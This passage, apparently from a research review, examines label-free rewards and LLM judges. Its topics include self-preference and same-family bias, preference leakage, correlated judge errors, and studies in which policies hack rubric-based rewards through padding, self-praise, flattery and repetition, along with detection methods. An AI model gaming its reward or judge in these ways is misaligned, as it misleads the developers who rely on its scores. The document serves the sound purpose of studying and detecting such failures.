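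These results fit the findings on salience, because political leaning, which was a distraction in the PolitiFact test, was what the researchers wanted here. ICM significantly improved predictions for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents, whose views are harder to infer from their affiliation. Among countries, predictions improved a lot for Turkey and Jordan, did not improve significantly for Nigeria and Russia, and got worse for Brazil. Qiu and colleagues' theory would also predict such differences, since a model's training data may contain much less about some groups than others.

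A few human labels can help with the weaker groups. Mahbub and colleagues supplied four true survey answers for each of the three lowest-scoring countries, choosing the questions on which ICM was least certain. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 percentage points to 70%, compared with 42% when they chose the four questions at random. Part of that rise may be luck, since they picked the countries for their low scores and each run of ICM received only one of the four answers. Choosing questions by uncertainty can also miss errors, because a method can be confident while following the wrong concept, as the political claims showed.

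### A test set that separates rival concepts

Randomly chosen pairs of answers are a poor test of whether a model has learned the wrong idea of "better", because the right and wrong ideas usually favor the same answer. If the more confident answer is also the more helpful one in 90% of pairs, labels based only on confidence will be 90% accurate, but they will be wrong on every pair where confidence and helpfulness conflict. A small human-labelled set of these conflicting pairs can therefore reveal more than a much larger random sample.

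*R-Align* (2026) offers evidence that this problem is common in reward models that explain their choices. These models often picked the right response but gave an unsound reason for it. The rate of this ranged from 36.7% to 62.4% across three benchmarks for one model, and from 20.1% to 40.0% for another. These figures are only a rough guide, because Gemini 3 Pro judged the reasons and because a stated reason may not be the real cause of a choice.

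Suppose a developer has two label-free signals for helpfulness and worries that they reward agreeing with the user. The developer collects 100 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. In one, the user wants to know whether the train or the car is cheaper for a trip into the city. The better answer includes the cost of parking and recommends the train, while the worse one leaves out parking and recommends the car. Each question has three versions with the same two answers: one where the user gives no opinion, one where the user adds "I'm fairly sure the train is cheaper", and one where the user adds "I'm fairly sure driving is cheaper". People choose the better answer in each version, and the developer keeps only the questions for which their choice stays the same.

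The signals might then match people's choices at these hypothetical rates:

| Version | Signal X | Signal Y |
|---|---|---|
| User gives no opinion | 80% | 80% |
| User agrees with the better answer | 84% | 98% |
| User agrees with the worse answer | 77% | 35% |

Signal Y rewards agreement with the user. But suppose that in ordinary data, users give no opinion 70% of the time, agree with the better answer 25% of the time and agree with the worse one 5% of the time. Signal Y would then match people's preferences on 82% of pairs and Signal X on 81%. A developer who picked the signal that best matched human labels on ordinary data would choose Signal Y, and reinforcement learning would teach the policy to tell users they are right.

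The version without an opinion shows how often each signal is wrong for other reasons. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a similar comparison to look for misleading shortcuts in text classifiers. It checks whether a classifier chooses the wrong label more often when a surface cue points to that label than when the cue is absent.

This kind of test finds only the rival meanings of "better" that developers think to include. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives a starting list: length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. It compared preference models with the majority choice of three people and found that the models leaned significantly towards these features. Developers can look for other rivals by running several label-free methods and asking people to judge the pairs on which the methods disagree.

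*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* also reduced the biases by training preference models on pairs designed to counter them. A developer who does the same will need new pairs for testing, since a model may pass on the pairs it was trained on without having learned the intended concept.

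## Whether a model judge is independent of the model it judges

An outside judge can catch a policy that has learned the wrong idea of "better" only if the judge doesn't make the same mistake. Measuring how often the judge agrees with people isn't enough to show this, because two equally accurate judges can be wrong about different pairs.

Suppose people have judged 1,000 pairs of responses, and a label-free signal picks the response they preferred in 800 of them. Two possible judges also match people on 800 pairs each. Judge A's errors are unrelated to the signal's, while Judge B makes most of the same errors as the signal.

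| | Judge A right | Judge A wrong | Judge B right | Judge B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal right | 640 | 160 | 740 | 60 |
| Training signal wrong | 160 | 40 | 60 | 140 |

Of the 200 pairs that the signal got wrong, Judge A gets 160 right and Judge B gets 60. Judge A is therefore much more likely to mark down a policy that has learned the signal's mistakes. But Judge B seems to confirm the signal more strongly, because it agrees with the signal on 88% of all pairs, compared with 68% for Judge A.

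### Self-preference and real quality

A judge is least independent when it scores its own responses, as GPT-4 Turbo does on AlpacaEval 2.0. But a model that usually picks its own responses isn't necessarily biased, because they may be better.

To separate bias from quality, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared the win rate a judge gives its own responses with the win rate that "gold" judgments give the same responses. They call the difference the DBG score:

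$$\text{DBG} = \text{average over prompts of } \left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

Here $\delta$ is how much better the judge's response is than its rival's, $b$ is the judge's bias towards its own response, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve. A positive score indicates self-preference.

The correction can reverse a conclusion about self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct slightly underrated its own responses when comparing them with those of a Llama model. It gave them a win rate of 52.3%, while the gold judgments gave them 54.5%. Without the gold judgments, Qwen would have seemed to favor its own responses, because the Llama model gave them a win rate of 50.0%.

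Small models had the highest DBG scores. When two pretrained Llama 3.1 models judged their own responses against each other's, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 21.6 points and the 70-billion-parameter model 0.4. Among Qwen2.5 chat models, the score fell from 41.7 at half a billion parameters to 2.1 at 14 billion. Some of this trend may reflect poor judgment rather than self-preference. A judge that guesses at random gives its own responses a win rate of about 50%, so if their gold win rate is 10%, it gets a DBG score of about 40 without favouring itself.

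The score can also understate bias when one model is much better than the other. The reasoning model QwQ-32B gave itself a win rate of 93.0%, 0.6 points above the gold rate of 92.4%. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, also a reasoning model, gave itself 53.8%, 4.8 points above its gold rate of 49.0%. That difference is eight times as large, but a win rate of 92% has little room to rise. If the quality gap were the same on every prompt, the underlying bias $b$ would be about 0.09 for QwQ and 0.19 for the DeepSeek model, which is only about twice as large.

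The gold judgments are also less reliable than the word "gold" suggests. Chen and colleagues made them by combining the verdicts of three other models, which matched people's choices on 74 of 100 test pairs. Any preference these models share with the judge therefore counts as quality.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, compared answers of roughly equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 models' answers to 100 prompts, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers measured how often each model chose its own answer over an equal one, regardless of which came first. They then subtracted how often it chose a given answer when neither answer was its own.

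LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer only 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. Only three of the 13 models that could reliably pick out a much better answer came within eight points of neutral, so developers can't assume that a capable judge is unbiased. These figures depend on ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini, however. If those two overrated Claude's answers, for example, Claude may have been right to reject them.

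Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference bias by asking judges to choose the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then taking the majority choice. Across four strongly biased models, this cut the bias by 31.5% on average, though most of the improvement came from LongCat. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

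### When the judge helped to train the policy

A judge can also favour a policy that learned from its outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied three relationships between the judge and the model that generates training data: they are the same model, one descends from the other (by further training or by learning from its outputs), or they belong to the same family.

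They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. Copies of two smaller pretrained models, known as students, each learned to imitate one set of answers. The three larger models then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0. For two students and the two judges that taught them, the preference leakage score simplifies to

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_1 - b_1}{a_1 + b_1} + \frac{a_2 - b_2}{a_2 + b_2}\right)$$

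where $a_1$ is the win rate that student 1 gets from its own teacher, $b_1$ is the win rate it gets from the other student's teacher, and $a_2$ and $b_2$ are the same for student 2. If each judge gives its own student 62% and the other student 38%, the score is 24%.

For students based on Mistral-7B, the score was 23.6% when GPT-4o and Gemini were the teachers and judges, and 16.4% for Llama and Gemini. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was −0.1%. Students based on Qwen2.5-14B showed the same pattern. Further tests with the GPT-4o and Gemini students varied how closely the judge was related to the data generator:

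| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers to the same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator had learned from the judge's answers, then answered different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

The results for inherited data show that a judge's preferences can pass through an intermediate model with little loss. A developer could use training data from an apparently unrelated model without knowing that that model had learned from the judge.

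However, most of these students learned by imitation, while many label-free methods train on preferences between the policy's own responses. When Li and colleagues had the larger models choose between two student responses and then trained the student with direct preference optimization, the leakage score was only 5.2%. In an even match, that is roughly the difference between win rates of 53% and 47%. The low score is reassuring for methods based on AI feedback, but a gap of that size could still decide a close comparison, and the experiment covered only one round of training.

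Leakage was worst on subjective questions. Mathematical questions showed the least, while writing and programming showed more. Leakage was also worst for the smallest student in each of three model series. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly pick up surface features of their teacher's answers, such as formatting. Leakage of this kind would be a concern for low-budget experiments, which often use small models and open-ended prompts.

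The judges didn't seem to recognise their students' responses, since they did about as well as guessing when asked to identify them. But a small classifier trained on the students' responses identified which of the three had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the responses did carry traces of their source. Rewriting the responses to remove their style lowered one pair's leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect for self-preference. After another model rewrote both responses in the same lively style, the smaller Llama model's DBG score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

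Rewriting the responses is not a dependable fix, though. In a test on human-labelled pairs, Li and colleagues measured how far GPT-4's errors favoured models that had learned from GPT models. Paraphrasing the responses raised this bias slightly, from 17.8 points to 18.7. Adjusting the verdicts using a held-out set of examples lowered it to 7.3.

### Judges from the same family

A judge may belong to the same model family as the policy's starting model even if neither learned from the other's outputs. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a shared family with a crossed design, in which judges from every family assess responses from every family. Four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) answered 194 prompts. Each family's judge compared responses from all six pairings of families in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments,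 and no judge assessed its own responses.

The obvious measure is how much more a Qwen judge supports Qwen's responses than those of other families. By this measure, Qwen's bias was 16.0 points and Yi's was −0.4. But Qwen also wrote the strongest responses and Yi the weakest, so the figures mostly reflected quality. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the responses fixed and changed the judge:

| Family that wrote the responses | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Difference in points |
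|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The average difference was 6.7 points. Verdicts that changed with the order of the responses counted as ties, which may have hidden some of the effect. Adding human judgments of quality to the analysis did not reduce the difference, but those judgments were noisy, with two annotators agreeing on only 66.5% of the items they labelled.

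Familiarity may explain part of the preference. Language models assign a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word), and the judges gave tokens in their own family's responses about twice the probability of those in other families' responses. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their statistical model, the coefficient for sharing a family with the judge fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. Sharing a family raised a response's odds of winning by about 35% before the adjustment and 12% after it.

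This does not prove that familiarity caused 61% of the bias. Something else could make a response both easier to predict and rated better by the judge, and the probabilities covered only the first 400 characters of each response. A stronger test would change how predictable a response is without changing its quality. The part of the family effect that remained after the adjustment was also statistically significant.

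### How far mixed panels help

Family effects can be smaller than this. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026) trained small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models to comment on stories and had larger models from the same families judge the comments. The Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other two judges did, and the Llama judge gave its family one 2.6 points higher, but the Qwen judge gave its family one 2.8 points lower. Awuni and colleagues tested judges from the same three series and found that Qwen favoured its own family by 7.6 points. Family preference therefore seems to depend on the task and the responses, so developers can't measure it once for a judge and apply the same correction everywhere.

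Using a panel of judges from different model families reduces the effect of any one judge's bias toward its own family. If one of three judges favours its own family by 6.7 points and the others are neutral, averaging their verdicts reduces the advantage to about 2.2 points. Leaving out the related judge would remove it. Stahl and colleagues found that the majority vote of their three judges matched human ratings better than any single judge did, but the correlation was still a modest 0.38 for how constructive the comments were overall. A combined score from three reward models trained on a small amount of human rating data reached 0.43, even though the judges were much larger models.

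Mixing model families works less well against errors that all the judges share because they learned from similar text or from one another's outputs. Awuni and colleagues cite two studies of this problem. Goel and colleagues (2025) found that judges favour models that behave like them, even models from other families. Kohli (2026) studied correlated errors in panels of judges and summarised the result in the title, *Nine judges, two effective votes*.

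A standard formula for averaging shows how a panel could lose so many votes. If $n$ judges are equally accurate and every pair of them has errors with correlation $\rho$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Nine judges are worth only two when $\rho$ is about 0.44. In the example at the start of this section, the errors of Judge B and the training signal had a correlation of 0.625. At that level, nine judges would be worth one and a half, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.6.

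Most of the measures of bias described above can't detect shared errors, because they compare model judges with other model judges. If every judge gave the same bonus for needless reassurance, the preference leakage score and the family effect would both be zero. GPT-4o's near-zero leakage score with Llama could therefore mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both judges rewarded the same features in both students.

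Human labels can resolve whether a judge is independent of the model, especially on pairs where people disagree with the training signal. In the opening example, Judge B is wrong on 70% of the pairs that the signal got wrong but on only 7.5% of the rest, while Judge A is wrong on 20% of each group. A developer can make the same comparison for each judge on a panel and for the panel's majority vote, since the judges can share an error that no measure based on model family would reveal.

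### What to disclose about a judge's ancestry

Readers can't assess a judge's independence from its name alone. They also need to know the exact version of every model that influenced the policy or the test, and how these models are related. Yuan and colleagues' study of self-rewarding models shows why each role matters:

| Role | What to disclose | In Yuan and colleagues' study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Family, and any earlier training on human or AI feedback | Llama 2 70B, a pretrained model |
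| Source of the training signal | Models that wrote the prompts, example answers, rubrics or labels | The policy's own grades, after training on human-written answers; a separate model wrote new prompts |
| Judge | Family, known training on other models' outputs, and use of human preferences | GPT-4, which had learned from human preferences |
| Opponent | Any relationship to the judge | Earlier versions of the policy; GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval |

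The likely direction of a judge's bias depends on whether the judge is also the policy's opponent or the source of its training data. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares the policy's outputs with its own, so self-preference would make the policy look worse than it is. If GPT-4 Turbo had also supplied the policy's training data, preference leakage would make the policy look better. The two biases could then partly cancel out, and a single win rate would not show this.

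Developers should therefore report results for each judge separately as well as for the panel. Yin and colleagues trained both a Gemma and a Llama model and used a Llama judge alongside GPT-4 and Qwen judges, so the judge and the trained model shared a family in some comparisons but not in others. Developers should also report how the result changes when they remove related judges. Awuni and colleagues found that a panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome from a balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons. They also recommend recording the probability each judge assigns to the responses, where the judge's provider makes it available.

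Developers will often have to list a judge's training data as "unknown", because few companies say which other models' outputs they trained on. Developers can still publish how often the judge makes the same errors as the training signal on pairs that people have labelled.

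## Whether agreement with people survives training

If a judge slightly overrates long answers, reinforcement learning can teach the policy to pad every answer, while the judge's agreement with people on a fixed set of answer pairs stays the same. Even a mistake too rare to matter on those pairs can become common this way.

Suppose a judge ranks any answer that ends by praising the user's question above any answer that doesn't, and one answer in 100 ends this way. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so this bias can lower the judge's agreement with people by at most two percentage points. But training rewards these endings, so they become more common. Once every answer has one, the judge will rank the trained policy above its starting model on almost every prompt, even if nothing else has improved. This may also be how the policy in Constitutional AI came to add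 stock reassurance to most of its answers after too much training.

### Selecting responses without training

Benchmark agreement can mislead even before training, when developers only use the feedback to pick the best of several responses. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, using reward models that score captions and answers about images. They trained each model to score a web caption above an altered copy, such as one that changed a red fence to blue, so training needed no human preference labels.

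Two of these reward models were trained on different parts of the same data. They scored almost the same on one benchmark (59.7% and 60.3%). On a second benchmark, the first model was worse than the second at spotting invented details (72.0% against 78.4%) but better at reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%).

Li and colleagues then had their reward models choose among 16 candidate responses to each prompt. Benchmark accuracy did not predict which reward model would choose best. On hard questions where the policy was often confidently wrong, a reward model built on a 2-billion-parameter model beat one built on an 8-billion-parameter model by 3.6 points, even though the larger one scored higher on the benchmark.

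Another reward model was trained on the policy's own responses, which automatic checkers had labelled right or wrong. Selecting captions with this model cut the share that mentioned absent objects by 5.1 points, but it scored only 61.5% on a benchmark where the two earlier models scored 66.9% and 68.2%. The same checker supplied the caption labels and measured the improvement, so the caption test favoured this model. Still, the result is a good reason to measure agreement on responses from the policy that the feedback will score.

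### When the score rises and quality falls

Training puts more pressure on the feedback than selection does, because each update builds on the last. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the usual result. During training against a learned reward model, a policy's "gold" reward, which stood for true quality, rose to a peak and then declined. This decline is called overoptimization. A single test near the peak would suggest that the feedback works well.

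Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the same pattern when a language model supplies the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt came with a model-generated rubric. A training judge decided whether the response met each criterion, and the reward was the share of the rubric's total weight that the response earned.

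GPT-4o-mini served as the weak training judge and GPT-OSS-120B as the strong one. A reference panel of three models from different families (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) judged the same responses on the same criteria but never supplied a reward. Because the rubric is the same, any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's comes from a difference between the judges.

To measure how much of the policy's apparent progress is false, Mahmoud and colleagues look at criteria that the training judge has only just started to credit. Checkpoints are 25 training steps apart. For criterion $k$ of prompt $i$, $N_{i,k}$ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion at this checkpoint but did not at the previous one. $J_{i,k}$ is 1 if all three panel models reject it. With $w_{i,k}$ as the criterion's weight in the rubric,

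$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

If the judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
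| Match with medical experts (macro-F1) | 76.3 | 80.2 |
| Match with science experts (macro-F1) | 74.5 | 80.1 |
| Exploitation rate during training, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate during training, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Macro-F1 averages a judge's accuracy scores for passes and failures, with 100 as a perfect match. The two judges' scores differed by only about four to six points. A developer who saw only those scores might reasonably have picked the cheaper judge, and would not have guessed how differently the two would hold up in training.

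The experts' labels also limit what the panel can show. Medical and science experts had marked about 3,200 criteria in each field as met or not met, and the panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against those labels. That is within the range of agreement between human graders but hardly better than the strong training judge, so when the panel rejects something the strong judge credits, the panel may be wrong. The experts had marked responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from the trained policies, so nobody tested the panel against experts on the responses where shared errors between judges would do the most harm.

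The measured exploitation rate also depends on how the checking model is configured. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried three configurations on the same 45 rubrics, with the same responses written to exploit them and the same judge's scores, and got rates of 33.3%, 75.6% and 66.7%.

The rate can also rise without the policy exploiting the judge any more than before. Suppose 100 criteria gain credit between two checkpoints, 60 through real improvement and 40 through the judge's errors. If real improvement later slows to 20 criteria while the errors stay at 40, the rate climbs from 40% to 67%. The scores are better evidence of hacking. In medicine, the weak judge's score kept rising to the end of training, while the panel's rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by about the middle and then slipped to 0.36. By the panel's standard, all of the policy's improvement therefore came in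 about the first half of training.

Scores on HealthBench, a benchmark that uses rubrics written by physicians, followed a similar pattern with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Larger policies, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, also started with an exploitation rate near 39% when trained with the weak judge, and the rate rose by about 25 percentage points.

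Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some, as when a criterion requires a diagnosis and the reason for it but the response gives only the diagnosis. In 35%, the judge credited something that the response implied but never stated. In the remaining 29%, the response covered a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions.

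### An accurate judge with an incomplete rubric

A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against its starting model on 500 prompts, using the panel models as judges. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they applied the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they rated the responses without it.

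| Rating without the rubric (1 to 7) | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics' weights are a plausible explanation. About 90% of the weight went to things a response should contain, such as a particular fact or a suggestion to see a doctor, and under 9% went to things it should avoid, such as false statements. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way an answer could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of criteria the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those about what to include, and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for those about what to avoid. Its average response grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

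However, the ratings without the rubric are not neutral, because the judges were prompted to mark down padding and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Judges following those instructions would tend to reject the kind of response that this training produces. Nobody asked people which responses they preferred, and people often choose the longer one, as Chatbot Arena's users did. The drop in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the instructions, because a separate count of factual claims also showed more incorrect ones as training went on.

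The size of the effect varied with the prompts and the judge. On HealthBench's prompts, the same policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. Training with the strong judge also lowered quality less than training with the weak one. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science with the strong judge, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak judge.

### A stopping signal from the policy itself

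Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten responses to each question. They then measured how probable the policy found these responses with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \left[\ell(\text{response} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{response} \mid \text{question, rubric})\right]$$

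Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. $\Delta$, which they call the self-internalization gap, is normally negative because the responses are easier to predict with the rubric in context. If training teaches the policy to write without the rubric what it would write with it, the gap moves towards zero.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the last checkpoint, so it did not signal when to stop early. In the medical runs with the weak judge, across three sizes of policy, stopping at the gap's peak left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping at the training judge's peak. The improvement is modest, but the check needs no outside judge.

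It works because the policy can often follow a rubric better than the training judge can grade against it. Before any training, responses written with the medical rubric in view scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the highest score the weak-judge run reached without the rubric in view.

But the gap measures only progress towards the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept improving to the end, even though the judges without a rubric preferred the starting model. A developer relying on the gap would have stopped at the right time by the rubric's standard, but would have missed the loss of accuracy and concision.

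### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary run, several biases act at once and nobody knows the true quality of a response. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got round this by adding a known bias to the reward:

$$\text{training reward} = \text{ordinary judge's score} + 0.5\,b$$

A second judge set $b$ to 1 if the response contained a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. Because the researchers recorded the two parts of the reward separately, they could see when the policy's responses began to receive the bonus.

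They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one of instructions and one of health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, with the training reward still climbing while the ordinary judge's score levelled off or fell. The exceptions were blessings on the instructions and layout on the health questions, perhaps because the policy rarely produced these features there and so was rarely rewarded for them.

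Hacking began between step 68 and step 478, and it began earlier when the feature had tended to appear in good responses during the first 60 steps. On the instruction dataset, for example, hacking began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in successful responses, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was less common in them. Six runs are too few to establish this as a rule, but the pattern is worrying for anyone who relies on labelled pairs. If a judge favours a feature that usually accompanies good answers, its agreement with people suffers little, yet the policy may exploit that feature first.

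Hacking also affected benchmark results. Training on the health questions without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, where a model judge compares whole responses, some hacked policies showed little or no decline. Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge scored responses higher for the same features the policies had learned to produce.

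The experiment can't show how common or severe hacking is in practice, because the planted bonus was large and the ordinary judge has its own biases, but it is better evidence of how hacking starts.

### Changing the criteria at every step

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make the reward harder to exploit by scoring each response on only part of its rubric. At each training step, they randomly removed about 30% or 50% of the criteria, dropping the same ones for every response to a given prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is removed.

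Qwen3 models were trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and a separate "gold" judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the policy on prompts and rubrics from outside the training data. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's gold score on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. By step 600, the gold score on science questions had fallen about 22 points from its peak.

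| 8-billion-parameter policy | Peak gold score | Average gold score, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and the science policy still lost 16.4 points from its peak. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similarly worded criteria together, so that a near-copy couldn't keep rewarding the same trick. This raised the average gold score by a further 0.8 points in medicine and 1.5 in science.

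The smaller improvements may be partly due to chance, because every setting except the 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions was run only once. With half the criteria dropped, that policy's average gold score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in another, compared with 23.2% with the full rubric. The seven-point gain in science is much larger than the 3.1-point difference between those two runs, but most of the medical gains are not.

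### Whether a fixed bias can separate two curves

Yang and colleagues treat it as a sign of hacking when the gold score falls while the training score rises. They argue that a fixed bias in either judge could not produce this pattern, because it would only shift that judge's curve up or down by a constant. This holds if the bias adds the same amount to every response, but not if the bias depends on a feature that training changes, such as length.

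For example, suppose true quality stays at 60 points throughout training while responses grow from 300 to 900 words. The training judge adds one point for every 100 words, and the gold judge subtracts one.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 60 | 60 |
| Training judge's score | 63 | 69 |
| Gold judge's score | 57 | 51 |

The curves move apart by 12 points, although each judge applies the same rule throughout and response quality does not change. More generally, if a judge adds $c$ points per word, its average score changes by $c$ times the change in average length, plus any change due to quality.

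Yang and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that their test can't rule out a gold judge whose errors change with the policy's responses. Response length did change in their runs, and late in the science run without dropout, every response reached the maximum. Responses that long may also stop mid-answer, which would lower quality for a reason that has little to do with fooling the judge.

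There is other evidence of hacking. Late responses from the policy trained on the full rubric consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. And because the gold judge gave a separate verdict on each criterion, a bias against long answers probably affected its score less than it would have affected an overall rating. The policy probably exploited the training judge, but the size of the fall in the gold score does not reliably measure how much quality fell.

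People could settle the matter by comparing responses from the peak with responses from the end of training, including pairs where the two responses are similar in length. If they prefer the earlier responses in those pairs too, how the gold judge scores length can't be the whole explanation.

### Confidence and majority votes

In maths and code, researchers can check answers against a key or run the program, so they don't have to rely on a reference judge that may be biased. This makes maths and code good tests of rewards based on a model's own confidence or on agreement among its answers.

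He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why such rewards work at first. Take majority voting, and let $p$ be the probability that the policy gives its most common answer to a question. If training fully optimised the reward before the next vote, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the current policy. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 40% goes to 64% and then to 83%. Real updates are smaller but push in the same direction, and as long as the most common answer stays the same, its probability approaches 100%. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. The method therefore helps on questions where the model's favourite answer is correct and entrenches the mistake where it isn't.

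Training on single questions confirmed this. In 22 of 25 cases, the model ended with its initial verdict, right or wrong, and was more confident in it. In the other three, its verdict changed from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once.

On a full dataset of maths problems, majority voting at first matched training on the true answers. Then the reward went on rising while accuracy fell. He and colleagues tuned the settings of five rewards, and nearly every setting they tried eventually made the model worse. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps. The rewards failed in different ways:

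| Reward | What earns a high score | How it failed in maths |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Giving the most common answer | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from uniform | Accuracy declined gradually |
| Probability | A high probability for the response as a whole | Responses became too short |
| Token-level or trajectory-level entropy | Low average uncertainty per token | Responses filled with repetition |

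The last two failures follow from how the reward is calculated. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 35% and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.003%, so a policy can raise the reward by writing shorter responses. Averaging over tokens removes that advantage, but the policy can then raise the reward by repeating itself, because repeated text is easy to predict and lowers the average uncertainty.

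Results from programming cast doubt on He and colleagues' suggestion that averaging over tokens would probably reduce the bias towards short responses. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with four confidence rewards, all averaged over tokens. Responses still shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps. With rewards from running the programs against tests, they stayed at about 5,300. Repetition also increased under the confidence rewards.

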